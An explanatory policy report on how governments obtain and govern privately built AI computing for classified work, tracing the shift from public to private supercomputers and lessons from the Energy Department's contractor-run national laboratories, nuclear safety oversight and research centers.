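# How governments get and govern access to privately built AI computing for classified work

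## Why governments want private AI computing, and what must be governed

Frontier compute means the large clusters of AI chips that companies use to train or run the most capable AI models. Such a cluster links tens or hundreds of thousands of processors so that they can work on one problem. Governments used to own the world's biggest computers and ran their weapons calculations on them at their own secure sites. Private firms now own most frontier compute. A government that wants to use it for a classified workload (computing that uses or produces information the government has legally marked as secret) must therefore deal with an owner that has other customers, outside shareholders and staff the government has not vetted. It must also deal with such companies if it wants to use the models they train on these machines for secret work.

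Using commercial AI for national security is official policy in the United States. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he directed the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to adapt "the best commercial and open-source technologies" to their missions. He also wanted deeper partnerships with AI companies, as GovExec reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), and told agencies to protect frontier models and the data centers they depend on from foreign adversaries. The emphasis on commercial technology makes sense because the government did not build the leading models, and its own machines are far smaller than those companies use to build theirs.

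### The gap in scale

Until recently, the leading AI machines belonged to the US government. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) identifies the leader in June 2019 as Summit, at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Summit needed 13 megawatts of power and had cost about $200 million. Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, still led in June 2023. A year later a Meta cluster had passed it, and by March 2025 the leader was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Colossus had 200,000 chips, needed 300 megawatts and contained hardware that cost an estimated $7 billion. Over those six years, the private share of computing power in the study's dataset rose from under 40 percent to about 80 percent. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of all such machines, but governments publish more about their computers than companies do, so the true shift may well be larger.

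Public computing also kept growing, but more slowly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that it grew 1.8 times a year, against 2.7 times for private clusters. The difference is mostly money. Summit was a scientific instrument that depended on a budget, whereas private clusters attracted investors once models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown commercial promise. Bigger clusters produced better models, which brought in more users and more investment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or about 2 percent of the country's output. No legislature has approved comparable spending on computers. At the end of 2025, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing, by Epoch AI's count.

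Electricity gives a rough measure of how far apart the two sides now are. At the top of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) stands a campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2, in Memphis, comes next with 946 megawatts. On the government's side the natural comparison is El Capitan, the machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that serves the nuclear weapons program. It ranks second in the world on the November 2026 list from TOP500 (2026), which orders supercomputers by their speed on a standard benchmark, behind a Chinese system. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, in *El Capitan*, gives its peak power as 34.8 megawatts. So:

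- New Carlisle: 1,037 ÷ 34.8 ≈ 30
- Colossus 2: 946 ÷ 34.8 ≈ 27

El Capitan's peak power is the fairer comparison because Epoch AI estimates how much power a site can draw, not how much it actually draws. Using the 29.7 megawatts that TOP500 recorded during El Capitan's benchmark run would raise the ratios to 35 and 32. About four in five of Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the ratio for New Carlisle is probably between 21 and 42.

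Power is only a proxy for computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts that site's capacity at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit. El Capitan has 44,544 processors, and if each counts as one H100, the ratio is about 25, close to the ratio for power. The comparison doesn't particularly favor either side, but Livermore bought its machine for physics simulation, which needs more precise arithmetic than AI does, and a company may split its site among many unrelated jobs.

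Different companies may also own and use the same AI computing. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2 and uses them alongside Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. An agency that contracts with one of these developers may therefore not be dealing with the company that owns the machines.

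### What counts as secret

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines three levels of classification for most American secrets, based on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak. Disclosure of "Confidential" information would damage national security, disclosure of "Secret" information would cause serious damage, and disclosure of "Top Secret" information would cause exceptionally grave damage. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority may be the first to classify information, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage. They may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it.

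Because of that last condition, when a company trains a model for its own purposes, the model's weights (the numbers that are set in training and make up the finished model) do not become classified under the order merely because they would be dangerous in the wrong hands. An agency's use of the model can still produce classified material, because anyone who paraphrases classified information, or generates it in a new form, must carry the original marking over to the new document. A model's summary of a secret report is therefore also secret, as is all the processing that produces it. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone. That rule fits a system that can read a million public documents for an agency and connect them.

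A clearance is the government's finding that a person is eligible to see classified material up to a given level. To read any of it, the person also needs what the order calls a "need-to-know", a determination within the executive branch that they require specific information to perform or assist in a lawful government function. A technician with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no general right to read what passes through the machines. This is a problem in a computing cluster, where the people who maintain the hardware can often reach whatever is on it.

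A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, governs nuclear information. It created a category called Restricted Data. According to the definition reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what officials have declassified or removed from the category. Executive Order 13526 leaves such data to the Act. Under the order, information is unclassified until an official classifies it, but the Act's words "all data" have led to the reading, recorded in the Wikipedia article *Restricted Data*, that nuclear information is "born classified" even if no government agency created it. On that reading, if a company's staff used a private model on the company's own chips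 to work out part of a weapon design, the output would be Restricted Data even though no official was involved.

### Why an ordinary cloud region will not do

Cloud companies sell computing by the region, a group of data centers in one area. Customers share the site, scale their use up and down with demand, and connect over the open internet. These arrangements make a region cheap and convenient but unsuitable for classified work. Classified hardware must sit in a building the government has approved for that level of data, be maintained by cleared staff, and have no connection to the public internet. Clearing companies and their employees is a separate, lengthy process. The solution is usually to build a separate, air-gapped region, which is physically cut off from the public internet and reserved for government data.

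In July 2026, CoreWeave and Leidos announced a plan to install CoreWeave's platform inside Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, the sealed rooms in which agencies store and analyze classified intelligence. They had not yet signed definitive agreements. CoreWeave rents AI chips to the large AI companies, and Leidos is an established defense contractor. According to The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026), Leidos would contribute accreditation and secure design, which a commercial cloud company cannot supply by itself. The difficulty for CoreWeave is finding places where an approved rack may legally stand, since it already has plenty of chips, with more than a gigawatt of power in use. Classified work would be a tiny part of its business.

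Private ownership does not exempt a system from the requirements. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarizes the statutory definition of a "national security system" as including systems that others operate on behalf of the federal government, if they involve intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons.

### Ways of getting access

The simplest option is to buy a secure cloud service, in which the company owns the machines and the government supplies the data. A government with spare land can instead let a private developer build a data center on it and take part of the rent as computing capacity. Rent paid in goods or services is legally called in-kind consideration. On American military land, the usual instrument is an enhanced use lease, a long lease of land the military does not currently need. The US Energy Department also offered four of its sites to private builders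 of AI data centers in July 2025 (Lockwood, *government's role in AI*).

Hosting puts a company's machines inside a government laboratory, which in America a contractor usually runs for the Department of Energy. The department's partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle follows a model of "shared investments and shared computing power", according to its *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. Hosting appeals to governments because it is fast; when the department announced Lux and Discovery, two machines with the chipmaker AMD, it said such partnerships would cut the time to set up a supercomputer from years to months. An ordinary procurement would take longer but give the government clearer title to the machine.

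A laboratory can also bring in only a company's model and run it on its own state-owned computer. Finally, a government can compel companies to supply computing. The Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, lets the president require American firms to accept government orders and fill them ahead of other orders.

These arrangements divide up the property differently. The table gives the usual position, which a contract can change.

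| Form of access | Building | Chips | Model weights | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a secure cloud service | Cloud company | Cloud company | Model's developer | Government |
| Taking capacity as rent for land | Private developer, on public land | Developer or its tenants | Whoever developed the model | Government, for its own share of the work |
| Hosting a company's machines | Government | Company, or split by agreement | Whoever developed the model | Government, for its own share of the work |
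| Running a company's model on a state-owned machine | Government | Government | Company | Government |
| Compelling supply | Company | Company | Company | Government |

In every row of the table, the government owns its data but not the weights of a company's model, even where it owns the building and chips and employs the guards. A developer can therefore use its license terms to keep some say over how the government uses the model, even in facilities the developer's staff may not enter.

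### Computing without models, and models without computing

People often conflate two kinds of access to AI. Access to computing means being able to run programs of one's choice on a cluster. Access to a model means being able to query it or, at a deeper level, having a copy of its weights. A government can have either without the other. Before any company brought a model to its laboratories, the Energy Department had some of the fastest computers on earth but no frontier model to run on them. To train one, it would also have needed researchers, data and years of practice, and the companies had hired most of the people with that experience.

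Conversely, an agency can have access to a model without controlling any chips. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order, signed on June 2, 2026, encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days. The developer can run the model on its own machines and let officials send it questions, but the developer then receives those questions. An official who wants to know whether a model can help design a warhead cannot ask properly without typing in Restricted Data, so the model has to run on a machine approved for that data. Access to a model is therefore much less useful for secret work without access to suitable computing.

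Agencies can avoid some dependence on suppliers by using open-weight models, which anyone may download and which an agency can run on its own secure machines without asking permission. NSPM-11 provides for both open-source and commercial technology. But the leading American companies don't release the weights of their best models, so an agency that insists on the best has to negotiate. It has some leverage, because the memorandum directs agency heads to terminate agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). Losing the government's business may hurt a supplier, but termination also leaves the agency without the model.

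### Four questions

Whatever the form of access, somebody has to govern it, and four questions come up each time.

One question is who supervises the work and can stop it. A private owner answers to its directors and shareholders, who may not be allowed to know what its computers are being used for. The officials and legislators who are allowed to know have no authority over the rest of the company's business.

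Clearances limit who may do the work. The engineers who best understand a frontier cluster or model are company employees, hired from all over the world for their skill. Before giving any of them access to a particular secret, the government must determine that the person is eligible and needs to know it.

Conflicts of interest also arise because a company that hosts or advises the government sells to other customers and competes with other companies. Secrecy hides its conduct from the rivals who would otherwise complain.

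Testing authority is the right to examine a system for safety and to have the findings taken into account. The company holds the model's weights and the government controls the classified information, so an outside tester may need permission from both, and either can refuse. NSPM-11 sensibly requires assurance that the systems agencies field are "robust, steerable, controllable", but it is harder to say who could check this when the model belongs to the company and only the government may see how it is used.

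## The national laboratories: the state owns, a contractor runs

The US government has relied on outsiders for some of its most secret technical work since 1943. At 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, a university, company or consortium still employs the staff and runs the work, while the government owns the site and equipment. Officials call this model government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO). It gives the government far more control than a customer has over a commercial data center, but contractors have broken the law and mishandled secrets under it, and the department has often been slow to notice.

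### From Los Alamos to a standard contract

The Army planned to run Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, as a military post with its scientists in uniform. Several leading physicists refused to work on those terms, so the Army turned to the University of California. Under a contract signed in April 1943 and backdated to January, the university hired and paid the staff and bought their supplies. The Army owned the land and buildings, guarded them, and reimbursed the university's costs. Most of the university's regents did not know what the laboratory was for.

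Officials used contractors because they believed the government was too inflexible to recruit and keep scientific talent, and many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to a contractor's employees (Gallo 2026, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*). The wartime bomb program used industrial companies in the same way. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. In 1947 a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the sites and kept the arrangement, which the Energy Department inherited in 1977.

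The modern version is the management and operating contract, under which a company, university or consortium runs an Energy Department laboratory or plant. No other agency uses these contracts, according to *Department of Energy* (2016), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In fiscal year 2015 the department spent almost $19 billion on 22 of them, nearly three-quarters of its total spending. Only the head of an agency may authorize one, and the site must be wholly or mainly devoted to the agency's own major programs.

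The government owns the land, buildings and equipment. The operator is often a company that its parent organizations set up solely to run the laboratory. Triad National Security, for example, which won the Los Alamos contract in 2018, is a partnership of the research nonprofit Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. The laboratory's scientists work for Triad, but the Energy Department decides which of them receive clearances. When a new operator takes over a laboratory, most of the staff stay and become its employees.

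Officials direct the work through written authorizations, which let them add or change tasks, sometimes within weeks. The department pays all of the operator's allowable costs, as GAO's *National Laboratories* (1999) describes. The operator therefore risks little of its own money and earns its profit from a fee.

Each year the department sets goals for the operator, grades its performance, and decides how much of the available fee to pay. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2019) reviewed the evaluations for fiscal years 2006 to 2016, when the government spent almost $193 billion on these contracts, and found that operators had received more than 90 percent of the available incentives. Operators received half or less only three times, because of a major accident or problems with safety and security. The high grades might reflect good work, but the evaluations contained too little information about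 cost to judge an operator's overall cost performance. Because operators nearly always receive most of the incentive, it gives the department little influence over them.

Federal officials supervise the operator from headquarters and from a field office at each site. They can't watch everything, and since 2002 the department has relied more on "contractor assurance systems", the operator's own procedures for finding and reporting its problems. Gallo notes that the National Academy of Public Administration urged caution in 2013 because some of these systems were less mature than others and the department had not yet verified that they caught problems early. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026), a review of nuclear cleanup sites, found it unclear how the department could evaluate the systems without criteria for doing so or definitions of key terms.

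At the end of the term, the department can extend the contract or invite other bidders. Extension used to be the norm; the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. From fiscal year 1998 to 2009, Congress required competition for the laboratories unless the energy secretary granted a waiver and justified it in detail. Yet GAO found in 2016 that about half of the 2015 spending went to contracts the department had awarded without competition or after a single offer. Few organizations can run a nuclear weapons laboratory, and the department estimated in 2009 that a bid costs $3 million to $5 million to prepare. GAO's *Department of Energy Contracting* (2023) found that these contracts attracted fewer bidders than the department's other large ones.

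It is also uncertain how much competition improves a laboratory. According to Gallo, the department has said that in most cases its new contractors performed no better overall than the old ones, and that it might have got the same improvements without holding a competition. The department's view deserves some skepticism because Congress imposed the policy on it, but the claim is plausible because a change of operator leaves most of the staff and all of the buildings in place.

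### What went wrong

On June 6, 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, the plant near Denver that made the plutonium cores of American warheads. The aerospace company Rockwell had run it for the Energy Department since 1975. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes, including the illegal storage of hazardous waste, and paid a fine of $18.5 million, a record for hazardous-waste offenses. The fine was smaller than the bonuses the department had paid Rockwell for running the plant, some of them while the company was breaking the law. Rockwell argued that officials had known of its practices and approved them. A grand jury wanted to charge individuals from both Rockwell and the department, but prosecutors charged only the company.

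Rocky Flats exposed a weakness in the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) model that better contract terms would not have fixed. The Department of Energy wanted plutonium cores and Rockwell earned its fee by producing them, so neither had much reason to stop production over waste. Production stopped only after investigators from outside the department stepped in.

Ten years later the failure was in security. In March 1999 Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, a physicist whom investigators suspected of passing warhead secrets to China. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but they charged him with 59 counts over weapons codes he had copied onto unsecured computers and tapes. For years nobody had noticed the copying. Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count, and the judge apologized to him.

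A presidential advisory board led by the former senator Warren Rudman concluded in June 1999 that the Department of Energy was incapable of reforming itself. Congress responded by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organized agency, to give the weapons program its own chain of command while keeping it inside the department. The NNSA began work in 2000 and oversees the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia.

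Los Alamos's troubles continued in 2000, when two computer hard drives went missing. Gallo recounts that in 2004 the laboratory closed for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser partly blinded a student. Investigators later concluded that the classified disks whose disappearance had prompted much of the alarm had never existed. Someone had created bar codes for them but no disks, and the laboratory's record-keeping was too poor to show the mistake.

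On February 14, 2014, a drum of radioactive waste burst underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in the salt beds of southeastern New Mexico. The drum had come from Los Alamos, where workers had packed nitrate salts with an organic cat litter that reacted with the salts. More than 20 workers at the repository received small doses of radiation, and the site accepted no new waste for about three years. A consortium that included the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel ran Los Alamos at the time. The Department of Energy paid it only about $6 million of a possible $63 million for that year.

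That was a severe penalty by the standards of these contracts, but the largest fee the consortium could have earned was only about 3 percent of the laboratory's annual spending. The department agreed to provide more than $70 million for roads, water projects and other work to settle New Mexico's claims over the accident. The government owns the laboratory and pays the operator under a cost-reimbursement contract, so it bears most of the cost when the operator makes a mistake.

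The department then put the Los Alamos contract out to bid over concerns about performance, including health and safety, and chose Triad. The University of California had been part of the outgoing team, and press reports questioned how much would change, according to Gallo. Later problems include a June 2026 fire in a Los Alamos glove box (a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium), the fourth preventable one since 2023, according to federal safety officials cited in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026). Most glove boxes in the building lack the automatic fire suppression that the rules require.

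In August 2015 Sandia Corporation, the Lockheed Martin subsidiary that ran Sandia National Laboratories, agreed to pay about $4.8 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had used federal funds between 2008 and 2012 to lobby Congress and federal officials to extend its contract without competition. The company did not admit liability. The contract was worth more than $2 billion a year, so the settlement was small compared with what the company could have gained from an extension. The Energy Department later held a competition for the contract, and a Honeywell subsidiary took over in 2017.

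The department's own inspector general uncovered the lobbying, and the FBI uncovered the problems at Rocky Flats. At the waste repository, the department realized what was in the drum only after it burst. The model's routine controls, field offices and annual evaluations, did not prevent any of the three.

### Too little control, or too much?

People who run laboratories tend to make the opposite complaint, that federal officials supervise them too closely. In 2013 three think tanks that seldom agree, the Heritage Foundation, the Center for American Progress and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, objected to the "hundreds" of field-office employees who, in their view, ran research by proxy. They said decisions that belonged to research teams and laboratory managers went up a growing chain of command for approval, which took extra time and money.

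Congress had already asked for a wider review. The review panel was led by Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded the country's strategic nuclear forces. Its November 2014 report, *A New Foundation for the Nuclear Enterprise*, concluded that the NNSA had not become the focused organization Congress intended in 1999. The report found that the agency's separate status had produced overlapping staffs and unclear authority, and that its overseers checked compliance one transaction at a time. The panel recommended folding the agency back into the department under a stronger secretary and replacing large performance fees with fixed ones. Lockheed Martin owned Sandia's operator, which had an obvious interest in lighter supervision, but the panel's criticism of the NNSA's structure did not depend on that interest.

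A commission on the effectiveness of the laboratories reached similar conclusions in October 2015. It said that under the original arrangement the government would set the goals and provide the money, and the laboratory would work out how to reach them, but that this had broken down because the two sides no longer trusted each other. The commission wanted the laboratories to have more freedom in return for high standards of openness and accountability. The three think tanks had also said that the department should punish an operator that fails, even dismiss it, but should not respond by imposing new rules on every other laboratory.

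GAO has mostly emphasized the opposite risk. Since 1990 it has listed aspects of the department's contract management as vulnerable to fraud, waste and mismanagement. As management elsewhere improved, it narrowed the listing, in 2009 to the NNSA and the office that cleans up contaminated sites, and in 2013 to their contracts and projects worth at least $750 million. In 2025 it was still asking for better workforce planning and closer monitoring of construction costs.

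Both criticisms can be right, because an agency can require approval for small purchases and still fail to check whether its contractor's safety reports are true. The reform panels objected mainly to the volume of routine approvals, while most of the failures involved facts that nobody outside the operator had verified. Fewer approvals and more independent inspection would address both criticisms.

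Since 2025 the department has loosened its approval requirements and reduced independent review. In March 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed officials to let more junior decision-makers approve construction projects of up to $300 million, up from $50 million. By July 2026 the department's Office of Science had delegated approval of 20 projects at nine laboratories to the laboratories' directors, who are contractor employees, GAO reported. Officials expect delegating approval to save time and money. GAO agreed it was too early to tell whether it would, but warned that it could weaken federal oversight. Wright's directive also limits independent reviews of projects costing between $300 million and $1 billion.

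A broader change followed on August 13, 2026, when the department announced new operating directives for its laboratories and plants. Its *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) describes the old requirements as "outdated and duplicative". Members of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 46 revised directives and four cancelled ones, and in November asked the department's inspector general to investigate. They were concerned that the changes weaken safety protections and end standardized reporting of accidents and injuries. They also asked whether contractors had proposed or drafted any of the new language. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) partly answers that question. It says the department made the changes "with input from lab leadership", and Berkeley's leaders are employees of the University of California,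 the lab's contractor. Operators know best which rules waste their time, but they are also the people the rules constrain.

### Separating promotion from regulation

Congress has gone further and taken regulation away from the agency that wanted the work done. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to protect the public from its hazards. Critics came to believe that the commission neglected safety because it wanted the industry to grow. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspecting civilian reactors. Research and weapons went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

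The split gave private power companies an outside regulator but left the weapons plants and most of the laboratories under an agency that both set their production targets and wrote their safety rules. For years the department maintained that the federal hazardous-waste law did not cover its weapons sites, until a federal court in Tennessee ruled against it in 1984. By then plutonium production had gone on for four decades with little outside inspection.

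### A safety board that can only advise

Accidents at the civilian reactors at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led legislators to ask who was checking the military ones. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which is outside the Department of Energy and advises the energy secretary on public health and safety at the department's defense nuclear sites. The law, as quoted by a department official (Sosson (2026), in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*), describes the secretary as both "operator and regulator" of those sites. Congress left both roles with the secretary but added independent expert review.

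The board has about 110 staff, roughly two-thirds of them technical, and oversees about 100 facilities at ten sites, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. Resident inspectors at five of the sites report weekly, and engineers write monthly reports on the other five. The board publishes all of these reports. The law requires the department and its contractors to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the places, people and information it considers necessary. The secretary may refuse access to an individual who lacks the right clearance or does not need the information for their duties. The board's inspectors can hold clearances, so secrecy is not a reason to exclude the board as a whole.

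Its powers are otherwise modest. It cannot write regulations, fine anyone or stop work. It makes formal recommendations to the secretary and must publish them for comment. The secretary must answer in writing but may reject them. In 2019 the board recommended safety improvements at the tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and the department refused. In January 2024 the board found that Los Alamos had not analyzed some possible accidents in moving radioactive material around the site, such as a truck crashing off a steep cliff. The influence of such findings depends on the board's expertise and on publicity.

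That influence depends on access, which the department began to contest in 2018 with an order asserting that the department, not the board, should decide what the board could see. Congress responded in legislation for fiscal year 2020 that limited the secretary's power to refuse the board's staff and confirmed that the board could receive internal deliberations if it did not publish them. GAO also found the 2018 order improper. The department replaced the order and signed an agreement on access with the board in February 2022.

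The settlement lasted about four years. On March 10, 2026, Sosson and another senior official sent the department's field offices a memorandum. They told staff not to give the board draft standards or deliberative information, and to refer upward any request that might fall outside its authority. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) attached the memorandum to a letter to Wright the following month, in which it argued that the instructions revived the claims Congress had rejected.

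On the central issue, the board's reading of the statute is stronger than the department's. The statute requires access to what "the Board considers necessary", so the department does not decide what is necessary. The department does have a case, because the board is advisory and cannot give orders to operators. The board's remit is also limited to defense nuclear facilities, and a site may contain many other buildings. The remit excludes the safety of the weapons themselves, but the same passage entitles the board to any weapons information it needs for its own work. The officials also invoked the president's and the secretary's right to keep internal deliberations private, but Congress had already changed the law to settle that point.

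The consequences appeared quickly. In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) reported no denials of access in the preceding six months. A year later the board (2026) reported eight to Congress and called its difficulties the most significant in its history. One denial concerned the technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. The board had also been reviewing the electrical testers used there on nuclear explosives, where a stray current could be dangerous, and its staff had asked for 33 documents. In March the NNSA suspended its cooperation while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction, and the board could not complete the review.

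At the Nevada National Security Site, officials cut off reports, schedules and databases that the board's staff had long received. Nevada is one of the sites without a resident inspector, so the staff depend heavily on documents. Officials later restored some of the reports but blacked out anything they considered unrelated to defense nuclear facilities. In effect, the inspected agency was deciding which facts were relevant to the inspection. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the dispute continued in late November.

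The board has lost most of its members. It should have five and needs three for a quorum. Its chair retired in January 2025, leaving two members, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Another term ended that October, and Patricia Lee became the only member (Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025)). She alone signed the July 2026 report to Congress. The Spokesman-Review explained that after a year without a quorum, the board can no longer issue formal recommendations. It can still give informal advice, but the secretary does not have to answer that in the same way. Some department officials have cited the missing quorum as a reason for not replying to the board's requests. The board answers that the duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members it has. A president who dislikes the board's work can still weaken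 it by not nominating new members.

The board's staff still inspect and publish their findings. They reported two near misses in August 2026 at the waste repository where the Los Alamos drum had burst, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two 'near misses' in August, DNFSB says* (2026). Assessments in 2018 blamed a divisive relationship among the board's members for low morale and poor performance. GAO found in 2025 that the board had since carried out 36 of 41 recommendations for improvement.

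### How far the model fits AI

The differences between the Energy Department's Genesis Mission for AI and the Manhattan Project matter more than the resemblance for how the government controls its contractors. The comparison is still popular with the department, and the mission is "reminiscent of the Manhattan Project", according to a text published by Brookhaven National Laboratory.

The government owned the bomb plants and everything in them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it a legal monopoly by forbidding private ownership of plutonium and enriched uranium. Rockwell, the contractor at Rocky Flats, had plenty of other business, but it could not have sold the plant's plutonium cores to anyone else. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, earns most of its income from other customers, so the government has less influence over it when it threatens to reduce its fee.

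Replacing the operator, the strongest penalty in the GOCO model, would also work differently with an AI developer. When the department changed contractors at Los Alamos, the plutonium, computers and weapons data stayed, as did nearly all of the people who understood them. If an agency drops an AI developer, the developer keeps its weights and engineers, and the agency must find another model. In the department's experience, competition among laboratory operators is limited and perhaps not very effective. Competition among AI developers is stronger, but an agency loses more by switching.

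Cost alone would not stop the government from owning a frontier AI laboratory and hiring a contractor to run it. The NNSA estimates that a single plutonium plant at Savannah River could cost as much as $25 billion, more than three times the estimated cost of the hardware in xAI's Colossus in March 2025. A contractor would also be free of federal pay scales, which was the original reason for this arrangement. Keeping the laboratory current would be harder, because an AI cluster falls behind within a few years and a model often sooner, while a plutonium plant can serve for decades. The Department of Energy would need to buy new hardware repeatedly, at a speed its construction rules were not designed for, and its contractor would have to compete with private developers for the same researchers. A government laboratory could more realistically adapt, test or secure models than compete to build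 the best one. Companies have already begun to place their own machines and models inside the existing laboratories, under terms that leave parts of them in private hands.

Independent inspectors can in principle examine privately owned facilities, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with private reactors. Cleared inspectors could work at an AI company's secure site as the safety board's do at Pantex, supervised by an agency with no stake in using the model. But the board's right of entry comes from a law about the department's own facilities. To examine a private developer's weights, training records or safety tests, the government would need a new statute or the developer's agreement in a contract. The drafters would have to state who decides what an inspector needs to see, since the department has twice claimed that power despite a law that gives it to the board.

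## Research centers that give up commercial work for privileged access

AI developers would not willingly show their model weights to an inspector who works for a rival. The US government has had the same problem since it began hiring private engineers to advise it on weapons sold by other firms. It usually solves this by using a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a contractor-run center that gets privileged access to government and supplier data and in return accepts limits on competing for other work. Supporters of a national AI laboratory now want to set it up as an FFRDC.

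### What a center gains and gives up

The terms are part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, and for decades made up section 35.017. In 2025 the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, shortened and renumbered them. Agencies including the Department of Commerce (2025) have adopted the new text without waiting for a formal rule. The council proposed a permanent version in September 2026 but did not say when it would take effect, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

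The FAR Council's 2025 *FAR Overhaul* allows an agency to sponsor a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) only for a special long-term research need that "cannot be met as effectively by existing Government or contractor resources". The center then gets access to government employees, facilities and data, and to suppliers' proprietary information. Unlike an ordinary contractor, which sees only what its own job requires, an FFRDC may see information that several competing suppliers gave the government in confidence.

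In exchange, the center must work in the public interest, with objectivity and independence, and disclose its affairs to its sponsor. It must have no organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other business that could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. It may not use its access to compete with private firms. A written sponsoring agreement defines its purpose, settles who owns the assets if the relationship ends, and forbids it to bid against other firms for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. Its parent organization and sister companies may still bid for other work.

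An agreement lasts at most five years, but the sponsor can renew it any number of times. Before each renewal the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether another source could do the work, and whether the center has stayed objective and efficient. The head of the agency must approve the result. If the sponsor no longer needs the center and no other agency will take it on, the center must close.

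FFRDC status governs what an operator may see and sell. It is separate from the GOCO model, in which a contractor runs a government-owned site, though the two often coincide. The Energy Department's 16 contractor-run laboratories are both FFRDCs and GOCO sites. Its remaining laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, employs federal staff and is neither. The Pantex warhead plant is a GOCO site but not an FFRDC, because its main job is production. Many other FFRDCs have no government site and work from their operators' offices.

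In February 2026, 12 agencies sponsored 41 FFRDCs, according to Gallo's May 2026 report for the Congressional Research Service, the fullest recent account. Twenty-six are laboratories, ten produce studies and analysis, and five do systems engineering, which means specifying complicated systems and checking that their parts work together. The centers carried out more than $31 billion of federally funded research and development in fiscal year 2024, which was 17 percent of the federal total, up from 5 percent in 1953. The Energy Department's laboratories accounted for about $21 billion of that spending, based on adding up the entries in Gallo's list.

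### Three nonprofits

RAND, the best-known operator of study centers, began in 1946 as a project inside Douglas Aircraft. Both Douglas and its competitors were uneasy about an aircraft maker advising the Air Force on future weapons. In 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit. It now runs three centers for the Pentagon and one for the Department of Homeland Security. The four centers together spent about $235 million in fiscal year 2024.

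The Aerospace Corporation has a similar origin. In the 1950s the Air Force hired a private company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to direct the engineering of its ballistic missiles. The work let the company see other contractors' designs, so the Air Force barred it from making hardware for the missiles. Competitors still distrusted it, especially after it merged with a manufacturer in 1958, and a House committee recommended moving the work to a nonprofit. The Air Force set up Aerospace in 1960. Aerospace runs one center, which supports military space programs and spent $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2024.

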